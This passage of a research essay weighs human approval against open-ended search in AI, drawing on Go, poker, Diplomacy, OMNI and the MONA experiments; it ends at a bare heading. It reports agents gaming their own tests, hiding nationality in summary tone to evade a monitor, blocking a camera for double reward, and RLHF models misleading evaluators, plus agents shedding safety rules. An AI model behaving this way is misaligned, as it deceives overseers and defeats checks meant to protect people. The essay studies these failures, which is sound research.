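To measure the value of human examples, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a database of expert games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. A preference model that judged moves by their similarity to expert play would have favoured the weaker player.

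Another result from the same work is more dramatic but harder to interpret. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, but part of the gain came from a better network design. Two changes to the design each added roughly 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used much the same algorithm and network design, but it started from human games and used some human-designed inputs. This match comes closest to comparing a search that starts from human practice with one that doesn't, though the inputs may explain part of the difference. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human play had not kept it at a human level. If the human games or inputs did hold Master back, the loss was the difference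 in strength between two superhuman players.

During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered for itself five human joseki that Silver and colleagues traced, which are standard corner sequences that players have refined over centuries. It later came to play variants that nobody had known before. After 47 hours, its most common corner sequence was one that professionals often play, but it eventually replaced this with a new variation. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver goes further than the original paper and says that the program found all the human joseki before discarding some. He adds that top players now study its replacements.

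A program with no knowledge of human play rediscovered many of the conclusions human Go players had reached, which counts in favour of human judgement. A region approved on the basis of tradition would have contained much good Go. But it would have excluded the variants the program found later, which were the ones the people approving the region could have learned from.

### Strategies that experts had learned to avoid

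Experienced judges may wrongly dismiss a whole class of ideas because most of the examples they have seen were bad. The poker program Libratus, which defeated leading professionals in 2017, often bet far more than the pot. Noam Brown, who led the team behind it, recalls bets of around 10,000 dollars when the pot held only 100 or 200. Strong players had long ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no good reason. Libratus made them at the right moments and with the right mixture of hands, and professionals have since adopted the technique.

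In other cases experts understand an unusual strategy and still don't want to use it. Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other, built up a navy instead of the usual army when it played Germany. This left it exposed to an attack from France that rarely came. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, has copied some of its ideas. He suspects the full German opening would improve his average, but he still avoids it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

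Dharna and colleagues connect this with research on how people handle risk. Programs trained on reward maximise the average result, while people often give extra weight to the worst result. In a board game, that caution loses points for little benefit. It makes much more sense where a loss is permanent, so Zijlstra's reluctance is poor evidence that human approval is too conservative elsewhere.

Diplodocus also found a strategy that few judges would want outside a game. In one match, it repeatedly made moves that supported Zijlstra. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, it immediately launched a crippling attack on him. Betrayal is part of Diplomacy, but the example shows that a search rewarded only for winning doesn't distinguish clever openings from exploiting trust.

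### Where a verifier replaces opinion

The rules of Go, poker and Diplomacy determine who wins, so a program can try a move that every expert dislikes and find out whether it works. This makes human approval unnecessary as a test of quality, and unsurprisingly, approval would have been a poor substitute. In fields without such a test, somebody has to judge whether a strange result is valuable or a mistake, and removing the human judge leaves that question unanswered.

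Failure in these games is also harmless. AlphaGo's mistake against Lee lost it one game. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, and the losses harmed no one. No one could search for better ways to run a power grid or treat patients by failing millions of times, unless they had a simulation accurate enough to replace the real grid or patients.

The argument extends beyond games in some cases. Dharna and colleagues mention an algorithm that proposed physics experiments which researchers at first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. If the researchers' first opinion had decided what the algorithm could keep, they might never have run the tests. Laboratory tests could serve as the verifier here only because trying an implausible design was safe and affordable.

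Formal mathematics resembles Go in both respects, since a proof checker can act as the verifier and a failed attempt hurts nobody. But the language models used for mathematics are weak evidence for unsteered search. They first learn from vast amounts of human writing and then acquire mathematical skill through reinforcement learning, as Dharna and colleagues explain, and developers commonly train them on human preferences as well. A new proof from a preference-trained model would show that preference training does not rule out discovery when a checker decides whether a proof is valid, but it would not show how many other proofs the training had prevented. To find out, someone would have to give two versions of a model, one with preference training and one without, the same problems and computing time, and count the verified proofs.

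A checker also establishes only that a proof is valid. It will accept proofs of any number of true statements that nobody has a use for, so an open-ended search in mathematics still needs some way to decide which results to build on. If people or a model of their interests make that decision, they could discard a dull lemma that a later proof would have needed, so the stepping-stone problem can return even when every proof can be checked.

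### The searches that found nothing

Famous successes are a biased sample. Dharna and colleagues selected their 26 accounts because the results were surprising. Picbreeder's skull is one of almost 10,000 images that more than 1,000 users bred over seven years, according to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*. Neither source shows how often an unrestricted search produces something valuable.

Removing human judgement is not enough to produce discovery, as research on artificial life shows. Researchers in the field built simulated worlds in which creatures evolved with no goal beyond surviving and reproducing, and no human approval limited the search. Stanley and colleagues, who are enthusiasts for open-ended search, report that the creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, but did little else that was obviously exciting. Lehman and Stanley likewise note that Tierra, a world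 of self-copying programs, and similar systems all struggled to keep producing novelty.

Critics can reply that a search keeps its successes and can discard its failures, so a low success rate may be acceptable. Suppose an unsteered search has a 1% chance of a discovery worth 1,000 units, while a steered one has a 5% chance of a discovery worth 100. The expected values are 10 and 5, so the unsteered search is the better bet even though it usually finds nothing. But if it also has a 0.1% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 10, which cancels its expected gain. The reply works where failures waste only computing time, which is one of the conditions that made Go a favourable case.

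They can also point out that a developer can count the hours wasted on a fruitless search but has no record of what a filter prevented. The maze and Picbreeder experiments partly avoid this problem, because the experimenters knew in advance that a solution existed and could see when a search missed it. Nobody has that knowledge in a real search for something new. A rejected idea may also be found later by another route, in which case the restriction only delayed the discovery.

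## The case that safety and discovery are not two ends of one scale

A third group of researchers doubts that more human judgement has to mean more safety and less discovery. Both sides of the dispute so far assume that it does, and they disagree about whether the trade is worth it. The third group's experiments suggest that human judgement can help a search find more, while other work shows that people and tests often approve unsafe things. If both findings hold, a developer who steers a search could increase both safety and discovery, or reduce both.

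### Choosing tasks that people would find interesting

Most of what a search could try is worthless. A household robot could spend forever arranging cutlery in slightly different ways, and each arrangement would be new and learnable. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, use this example to argue that an open-ended search needs a way to judge what is worth learning. Their program uses a language model to make that judgment, on the theory that such models have learned human tastes from human writing.

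The researchers compared OMNI with two other ways of choosing tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent could practise 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, 90 they considered dull, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that it could never complete. One method chose tasks at random. Another favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing, a sign of learning. OMNI did the same, but it also divided the odds of choosing a task by 1,000 if its language model predicted that people would find the task boring. The researchers repeated the comparison in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and in a simulated kitchen where new tasks could be added without limit.

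| Median number of tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agent also learned more of the dull tasks, although it rarely practised them. Much of its advantage comes from practising interesting tasks more often. Only 15 of Crafter's 1,128 tasks are interesting, so an agent that picked tasks at random would spend 1.3% of its practice on them. Excluding impossible tasks raises that share to 14%, and OMNI's rule raises it above 99% if the language model judges every task correctly and the agent learns all of them equally fast.

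The same reasoning shows how good a judge has to be. Suppose a share $v$ of all artifacts is valuable, and the judge lets through a share $a$ of the valuable ones and a share $b$ of the rest. Compared with trying artifacts at random, guidance multiplies the number of valuable artifacts found per attempt by

$$G=\frac{a}{a\,v+b\,(1-v)}$$

If 1% of artifacts are valuable, a judge who rejects half of the valuable ones and 95% of the worthless ones makes the search about nine times as productive. If half of all artifacts are valuable, the same judge makes it less than twice as productive. Human taste can therefore be quite unreliable and still help a great deal if most artifacts in the space are worthless.

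In the Crafter test, however, the dull tasks were easy to recognise because the researchers made them by repeating interesting ones. None was a stepping stone that only looked dull. If the language model had wrongly dismissed one of the 15 interesting tasks, the agent would have practised it over 100 times less often than under the learning-progress rule. In the kitchen test, a language model also invented OMNI's tasks, while the other versions drew theirs from a random generator, so OMNI's result there partly reflects better tasks.

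### Choosing what to keep

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) applied a similar idea to Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the situations it reaches, returns to promising ones and explores from there. The original used handwritten rules to decide what to save and where to return, and explored by taking random actions. The new version used the language model GPT-4 to choose what to save, where to return and which actions to take. It solved 100% of a set of number puzzles, 84% of the tasks in a grid world and 92% of the games in a text-based cooking world. A version with the older kind of rules solved 38%, 4% and 0%.

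Those gaps overstate the value of human taste, because GPT-4 was also choosing the actions. When random actions replaced its choices, success in the cooking game fell to zero. A better test of approval is the version that saved every new situation but left all other decisions to GPT-4. Its success rates were 93%, 64% and 64%. Judging what to keep therefore added 7, 20 and 28 percentage points, although the last two figures come from only 25 runs each and have wide margins of error. Every task had a fixed goal, so the experiment shows that guidance can help a search through a large space but is weaker evidence about discoveries that nobody asked for.

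### Asking people what is different

People asked what they like may well reject anything strange. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead ask people which of two artifacts is more similar to a third. Their program uses the answers to build a map that places similar artifacts close together. It then divides the map into niches and runs MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best artifact in each niche. People decide what counts as variety, but the method doesn't penalize an artifact for being strange.

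For a simulated robot arm, the researchers scored each search from 0 to 100 on how many positions it could reach and how well. Their method scored 72.5, compared with 53.0 for the best method that worked out its own measure of variety without feedback. A search that used the true measure, the position of the arm's tip, scored 74.8. The feedback in this test came from a computer that compared the true positions, so the result shows what accurate feedback can achieve, but not whether people would provide it. Collecting all the feedback at the start, from random and mostly poor solutions, lowered the method's score to 54.5.

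They also used the method to vary pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The average visual distance between pictures rose from 0.405 to 0.517, and the pictures matched their prompts about as well as before. They used one model both to supply the feedback and to measure the result, which favours the method. But in a blind study, people also judged its pictures more diverse, by 66.7% to 24.8%, and preferred them by 58.4% to 31.9%.

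*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) reports a similar experiment with stories, in which a language model judged each text's quality and its place on scales such as romance to horror. This search found good stories across more of the range than a search that kept only the 100 texts with the highest quality scores. So the same kind of judge can narrow or broaden a search, depending on what it judges.

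### Staying close to human play

Diplomacy allows a more direct test, because researchers can run the same search with and without a penalty for departing from human behaviour. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a network to imitate human players of the version without conversation, then penalised a search for departing from the network's imitation. In games against copies of the imitator, a mild penalty gave a score about 5% higher than no penalty. In a mixed pool of programs, the penalised search averaged 32.9% of the points, the best search without a penalty 31.3% and the imitator alone 7.9%. Given the margins of error, the difference between the first two figures could be due to chance.

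*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the pull during training as well, and got a stronger result. Two versions of its program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game has seven players, so an equal share of the points is about 14%. The two versions averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA, a program trained without human data, averaged 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

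Diplodocus benefited from the pull toward human play during training as well as from starting with human play. A program that started the same way but then trained without that pull scored 15% against a pool of programs, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. The pull also didn't stop Diplodocus from finding the unusual German naval opening that Markus Zijlstra was reluctant to copy, though critics can cite that opening as something human approval might have rejected.

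In this game, though, a player needs tacit cooperation from the other people playing, and so has to behave in ways they understand. In a two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA became superhuman without human data. The Diplomacy results therefore support guidance where a system has to work with people, but provide little evidence about whether it helps in mathematics or chemistry.

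None of these experiments measured harm. Lu and his colleagues suggest that suitable instructions could steer their program away from unsafe behaviour, but did not test this. In Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* (2024), Lu calls open-endedness "one of the most dangerous areas of machine learning", because such a search might not stay within safe ideas.

### Approval that rewards persuasion

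The other assumption in the dispute is that whatever people approve is likely to be safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a language model on people's preferences, gives reason to doubt this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used an imperfect reward to train models to answer questions and write programs, and the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers or programs were wrong.

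The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. For the question-answering task, this reward did not depend on how well the models explained their answers, so evaluators often marked correct answers as "unsure".

Evaluators thus approved persuasive mistakes, which should worry people who rely on approval for safety, and missed correct answers, which should worry people who want discoveries. However, the experiment measured errors, which are not always harmful. Evaluators with more time or better tools might also have caught more mistakes.

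### When the trusted person is an imitation

Some developers try to keep a system close to what a trusted person would do so that they don't have to judge each output. They have no exact description of the person, so they penalise the system for departing from a model that imitates her. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, a 2024 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that this penalty can be unreliable because it is based on an imitation.

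The reason lies in how the penalty treats uncertainty. If a system always takes an action to which the imitation gives probability $q$, the usual measure of distance between them is

$$\ln\frac{1}{q}$$

Suppose the person would never take the action. Under her true behaviour, $q$ is zero and the distance is infinite, so no reward could outweigh the penalty. But the imitation is trained on her actions in a limited number of situations. That data leaves some uncertainty about what she would do in a new one, so the imitation may give the action a probability of 0.001. The distance is then only 6.9, and a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty.

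Repeating the bad behaviour adds little to the total distance. A cautious predictor keeps some weight $w$ on the hypothesis that, after a certain unprecedented event, the person will always behave this way. It therefore gives the whole sequence of bad actions a probability of at least $w$, so the total distance cannot exceed $\ln(1/w)$. With a weight of one in a million, the limit is 13.8 however long the behaviour lasts, an average of about 0.014 per step over 1,000 steps.

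Cohen and his co-authors think present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they found evidence in a fine-tuned language model that the theory may matter in practice. They propose instead ruling out anything the person *might not* do, so that the system holds back when it is unsure what the person would do. This gives more protection but would presumably also block more of the unfamiliar actions that critics want a search to try.

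### Safeguards that a passing test doesn't protect

An approval step can also let safety disappear gradually, without ever accepting anything that looks harmful. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies agents that rewrite the instructions around a fixed language model. An automatic test, called an acceptance gate, compares each new version with the old one on a batch of tasks and keeps the better one.

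In one of their environments, the agent did errands in a simulated world of apps, and its notes sometimes contained another user's password. Four written rules guarded against misuse. With the study's main model, either of two rules was enough by itself. One labelled each password with its owner, and the other told the agent to check a password against the requester's own. If an edit deleted one of these two rules, the new version passed because the other still prevented the harm. The next edit could then delete the remaining rule.

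The researchers proposed such deletions one at a time and recorded what different gates did. A simple gate, which kept any version that solved more tasks in its batch, left five of six agents misusing passwords in more than 5% of risky cases. Four of them had no rules left. The agents were no better at fresh tasks, solving 35.8% of them, compared with 40.0% for the original. The deletions had mostly passed because of random variation in the scores.

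A stricter gate accepted a new version only if its improvement was statistically significant. All six agents using it stayed safe, but it accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the simple gate.

Significance tests helped less when the rules made the work harder. In a simulated computer-operations service that allowed only three steps per job, an agent solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four rules and 100% with none, so deleting a rule could really raise its score. The strict gate left 7 of 12 agents unsafe, and the simple one left 11 of 12 unsafe. Testing on more tasks could leave more agents unsafe. When one important rule reduced success by 15 percentage points, a strict gate with 20 tasks per batch kept all six agents safe, but one with 40 tasks left all six unsafe because the larger test was better at detecting that the agent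 performed better without the rule.

Testing directly for harm only partly solved the problem. One gate ran 120 extra harm tests on each new version, and none of its six agents became unsafe with the original model. But most had lost the rules that served as a backup. When the researchers ran the same instructions with a weaker model, which relied mainly on the ownership labels, the agents misused passwords in 21% of runs, compared with 0.4% for agents from the strict gate.

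These gates were automatic, and a person reading the edits might have noticed a missing rule. But a trial of GEPA, an existing program for improving instructions, shows that noticing missing rules would not always be enough. In three runs, GEPA kept every password rule word for word, but in two of them it rewrote the template for the notes to include an instruction to log in with the stored details. With the weaker model, one of the two resulting agents misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40, while the original agent never did so in 80.

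So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, in two environments, and stronger models misused passwords much less often. Their work therefore shows how an approval step can fail but not how often it does. They also found a remedy, which was to restore the safety rules after each edit while letting a model rewrite the instructions freely. The resulting agents solved more ordinary tasks than any other group in that part of the study. The agents did no harm with the original model and misused passwords in 1.9% of runs with the weaker one.

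### Narrow search as a hazard

The agents with no backup rules were safe only under the conditions the gate had tested them in. Some researchers argue that restricted search generally creates this problem, because a developer who explores only familiar situations learns only about familiar failures. *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2025) claims that machine learning largely neglects robustness to unforeseen situations. The paper contrasts machine learning with biological evolution, which has kept life going through changes no organism could have predicted, partly by maintaining many different forms at once.

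On this view, open-ended search can be a safety tool. *Rainbow Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, used MAP-Elites to look for prompts that make language models misbehave. Each niche in the search pairs a kind of harm with a style of attack, so the search has to find many different weaknesses instead of returning to one. It found hundreds of successful prompts, and training on such prompts made a model more resistant. A search restricted to ordinary users' questions would have missed many of these failures. The researchers could explore widely because an unsafe answer in a test does little damage, although developers have to protect any list of effective attacks.

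Removing human guidance does not guarantee broad exploration, either. DORA explored Diplomacy without human restriction, but it practised only against copies of itself. It played very well against those copies but poorly against people.

### Four combinations

The table classifies the cases that bear on both safety and discovery. For the self-improving agents, "safer" means the agent stayed below the 5% limit on harm with its original model, and "more discovery" means the gate could find and keep real improvements.

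| | More discovery | Less discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Safer** | Free rewriting with the safety rules restored after each edit (So and colleagues); open-ended search for harmful prompts | The strict gate in the password tests, which kept its agents safe but rejected most small improvements |
| **Less safe** | The simple gate where the rules slowed the agent down, so deleting them raised its score | The simple gate in the password tests, where safeguards vanished for no gain; training on approval that rewarded persuasive errors |

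OMNI, Intelligent Go-Explore, the similarity judgements and human-guided Diplomacy belong in the left-hand column, but their rows are unknown because the researchers did not measure harm. The improvements in the password and operations tests were also gains on set tasks, a modest form of discovery. All four combinations are therefore possible, but the cases don't show how common each one is, or whether a developer can reliably achieve the combination in the top left-hand corner.

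### Early gains and late limits

Critics of restriction can accept all the evidence for guidance and still expect it to hinder discovery in the long run. Suppose 100 of 10,000 artifacts are valuable, and the judge from the earlier calculation rejects half of the valuable ones and 95% of the rest. A guided search then has only 545 artifacts to try, 50 of them valuable. A random search would find about 5 valuable ones in the same number of attempts. But the guided search then has nothing left to try, while the random one catches up after about 5,000 attempts and eventually finds all 100.

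Something similar happened in Go, where the network trained on expert games was stronger at first but the self-taught program overtook it within a day. OMNI kept its lead throughout training, but this is weak evidence against a limit that appears late in training. Its agent had learned 14 of Crafter's 15 interesting tasks, so a less restricted search had little left to find. Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Science News that systems of this kind are not truly open-ended, because they depend on language models that learned from human data and no longer change.

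Supporters of guidance reply that the model of human interest can be updated. Zhang and colleagues expect any fixed model to develop faults once a search optimises against it, and propose correcting it with fresh human judgements. The robot-arm experiment gives this some support, since feedback helped much more when the program kept collecting it. But people can only correct the model about things they can assess, so if a late discovery looks worthless to everyone, new feedback will repeat the mistake.

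People who favour restriction for safety can reply that faulty approval is a reason to improve the approval process, and that a loop with no check on harm would have accepted the dangerous deletions too. They can also argue that a judge who selects for interest makes a search better at finding interesting things, and that some of the most interesting inventions are dangerous. If guidance makes a search nine times as productive, the search may also reach a harmful discovery sooner, unless the judge considers harm as well. Judging harm becomes harder late in a search, when the artifacts are least like anything the judge has seen.

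## Experiments with agents trained only on what overseers approve

A judge can't reject a harmful result without recognising it, so developers could instead train a system so that it gains nothing from a harmful plan, whether or not anyone would notice the plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), at Google DeepMind. The agent learns from one step at a time, and any judgement about longer-term effects comes from an overseer, the person or system whose approval it receives.

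The agents had set tasks, so this was not open-ended search. But the method is designed to give up plans that people cannot follow, including good ones, in return for safety. Critics and defenders of the approved region disagree about this tradeoff.

### How MONA assigns credit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. In situation $s_i$, training favours the action $a_i$ with the highest value of

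$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the average total of all later rewards up to the last step $T$, with $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reducing the weight of distant ones. MONA drops the second term and puts the overseer's forecast in its place:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

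Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer gives thorough tests a reward of 0.8 and trivial ones 0.5. The agent can then expect to earn 0.6 for its program with thorough tests, or 1 with trivial ones. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training favours the trivial tests, because their total is 1.5 rather than 1.4. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests themselves, so it favours the thorough ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that trivial tests are the first half of a cheat, as long as it rates them slightly lower.

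Farquhar and colleagues call such a cheat multi-step reward hacking. It needs at least two steps, neither of which earns the high reward without the other. MONA removes the incentive because the first step gets no credit for what the second one earns. The incentive remains when a single action is enough, as when an agent is rewarded immediately for writing a program that lists the expected answer to each test. The agent also gains from making an action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control its current situation, reward and approval, but none to control later ones.

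Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in a blog post, also called *MONA*, that this is progress because single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and usually do less damage. They also admit that the method comes with no guarantee, since each step towards a serious hack might happen to be the one that looks best to people.

### Tests written by the agent that has to pass them

The first experiment turned the example above into a real task. The agent, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. Because the agent could already solve such problems, the researchers told it to act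 as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. They ran each method ten times and measured real quality with tests that the agent never saw.

Under ordinary training, the agent learned to cheat after about 500 steps. For one sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

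MONA may not account for all of this result. Filan (2025), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA didn't also lead to trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model, although told to check correctness, was somewhat biased toward more thorough tests. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded only correctness. Lindner considers the biased scorer a fair model of a human judge, who would also find ten identical tests odd. If so, MONA depends on judges having at least a slight preference for honest work, even when they can't say what is wrong with the alternative.

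Some agents also found the single-step cheat and wrote programs with a special case for each test. The length penalty removed the benefit of doing this. The researchers had to notice that problem and fix it themselves, as they would have without MONA.

### Loan decisions without nationality

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitoring model penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) matched the correct decision only 70% of the time.

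A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignores nationality does best by following cash flow, which gives an average reward of

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

An agent that uses nationality can score 1. The agents trained in the ordinary way scored close to 1 and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One described a Welsh teacher's finances as healthy and an English teacher with identical figures as having very little disposable income. When the researchers switched only the nationality on applications, these agents' scores fell sharply.

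The agents trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and switching nationality made no difference. They gave up as much as 0.6 in reward per decision, which an agent could gain only by using nationality. The researchers wanted the agents to forgo this reward. But the training rule is the same whether or not a hidden signal is unfair. If the signal had been an obscure but legitimate sign of creditworthiness that the overseer saw no reason to include, the agent would have had no incentive to pass it on either.

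The task also made it easy for MONA to do well. Nothing in the first step rewarded the agent for writing a useful summary. Lindner told Filan that the agent still did well because the applications were short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and it could repeat them all. He expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries unless the overseer also rewarded relevance.

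### A blocked camera

The third experiment used a small four-by-four grid so that the researchers could study longer plans. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. Its designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects that this has happened. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

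The researchers first trained a policy that always stopped at one box, and used its expected future reward as the approval. Blocking the camera doesn't help that policy, so the move gets no extra approval. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera, while those trained with MONA pushed in one box. The researchers also started MONA from an agent that already cheated every time, and it unlearned the cheat, which suggests that the method does more than keep agents from ever trying it.

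Heath (2026), an independent researcher, revisited this task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for a neural-network version, Heath found a reward hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA. Heath did not run new training to obtain these figures, so they confirm the original experiment's recorded results but do not replicate the experiment.

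Heath's own contribution was to replace the ideal approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers, trained on examples, estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the cheat, and the agent's reward was the difference between these two estimates.

| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
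| MONA with the best learned overseer (Heath's pilot) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row does not show what an agent gives up for safety, because the training was far too short. The pilot run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent had hardly learned to push a box, so it had little chance to learn to block a camera. Heath makes the same point and says that longer training might bring either competence or cheating. Most of the settings also had only one run each, and Heath discloses that language models helped to write the code and run the experiments.

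### How far ahead the agent may plan

MONA and ordinary training are two ends of a range. A developer can let the agent learn from the rewards of the next $M$ steps and rely on approval for everything after that. If $M=1$ is MONA itself, training favours behaviour with a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)+r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

With $M$ equal to the length of the whole task, the result is ordinary training.

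In the camera task, agents began to cheat once the horizon $M$ was long enough for them to connect blocking the camera with the second reward. The researchers then added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer who is not very good at the task. With a poor overseer and a short horizon, agents often failed to push in any box. A longer horizon made up for the bad advice, and Lindner says that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 still produced competent agents that didn't cheat. This safe range narrows as the overseer gets worse, because the agent has to plan further ahead to succeed, while cheating starts to earn more reward at about the same horizon as before.

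In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the safe horizon grew longer as that number rose. But a developer with a real system doesn't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes. Lindner also calls random errors fairly benign. An overseer who consistently favoured moves toward the camera might do more harm, but the experiments did not cover that case.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and the other gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that considers one step takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that considers two steps sees totals of −9 and 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that considers all three steps takes the first path. So a developer can't assume that each increase in $M$ will slightly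 improve performance and slightly reduce safety.

### Six ways to construct approval

The horizon matters less if approval depends on results. If an overseer waits to see how an action turns out before approving it, the approval reintroduces the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ranging roughly from the safest and most restrictive to one that recreates ordinary training.

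| How the overseer decides | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself after this action | Steps in plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Steps whose purpose she can see, even if she could not have thought of them |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Plans the predictor understands, including cheats it expects to score well |
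| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | Cheats that the agent can nudge her into completing |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Almost anything that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | Anything that ordinary training would teach |

The two language-model experiments used the second method. In the loan task, the researchers also tried something like the fourth. A fixed copy of the model made the decision, and they used its result as approval. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary again, because the fixed model responded to the tone.

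Filan suggested that the danger comes from an overseer with middling foresight, who can tell that a plan will score well but not why. An overseer who doesn't foresee that the plan will score well won't reward it, and one who sees exactly how it will do so will reject it if the method is bad. Lindner agreed that the middle case could happen, for instance with a prediction market, but expected it to be less common than the other two. His expectation is plausible for a person who imagines a plan one stage at a time, but less convincing for a company that approves a business plan based on a profit forecast.

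The second of the six methods is the most interesting for discovery because it lets an agent go beyond its overseer wherever a good idea is easier to recognise than to invent. Lindner gives the example of research proposals, which he often finds excellent although he wouldn't have come up with them. The methods in the lower half of the table allow stranger discoveries and cheats, both by the same means.

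### What Farquhar and colleagues concede

Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because people did not foresee its advantage. They also say that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They think this loss is worth accepting for systems far more capable than people, where a plan that people can't understand might be a disaster that nobody could detect in time.

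The researchers who developed MONA did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. They argued that the risks were still limited and that developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking, so developers should improve monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties so important that a developer cannot tolerate even rare, disguised failures. Training an agent against an imperfect monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. The advice to start with monitoring therefore stops applying as the potential damage from an undetected failure grows.

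Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the concession about move 37 goes too far. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move, and commentators seemed to understand it once they had seen it. A top professional might have rated it highly, even if a strong amateur would not have. Filan thinks some opening moves by AlphaGo's successors are better examples, because people could not see their point at first. Even so, playing about ten moves ahead in a game of around 200 was often enough to make the point clear.

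We can't tell from the mathematics how much performance an agent would lose under MONA. If the approval equals an expert's expected future reward, an agent perfectly trained with MONA does at least as well as that expert. If the approval comes from a perfect player, the agent plays perfectly. Between these cases, the agent's performance depends on how well the overseer judges moves she would not have played.

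### Measuring the discovery cost

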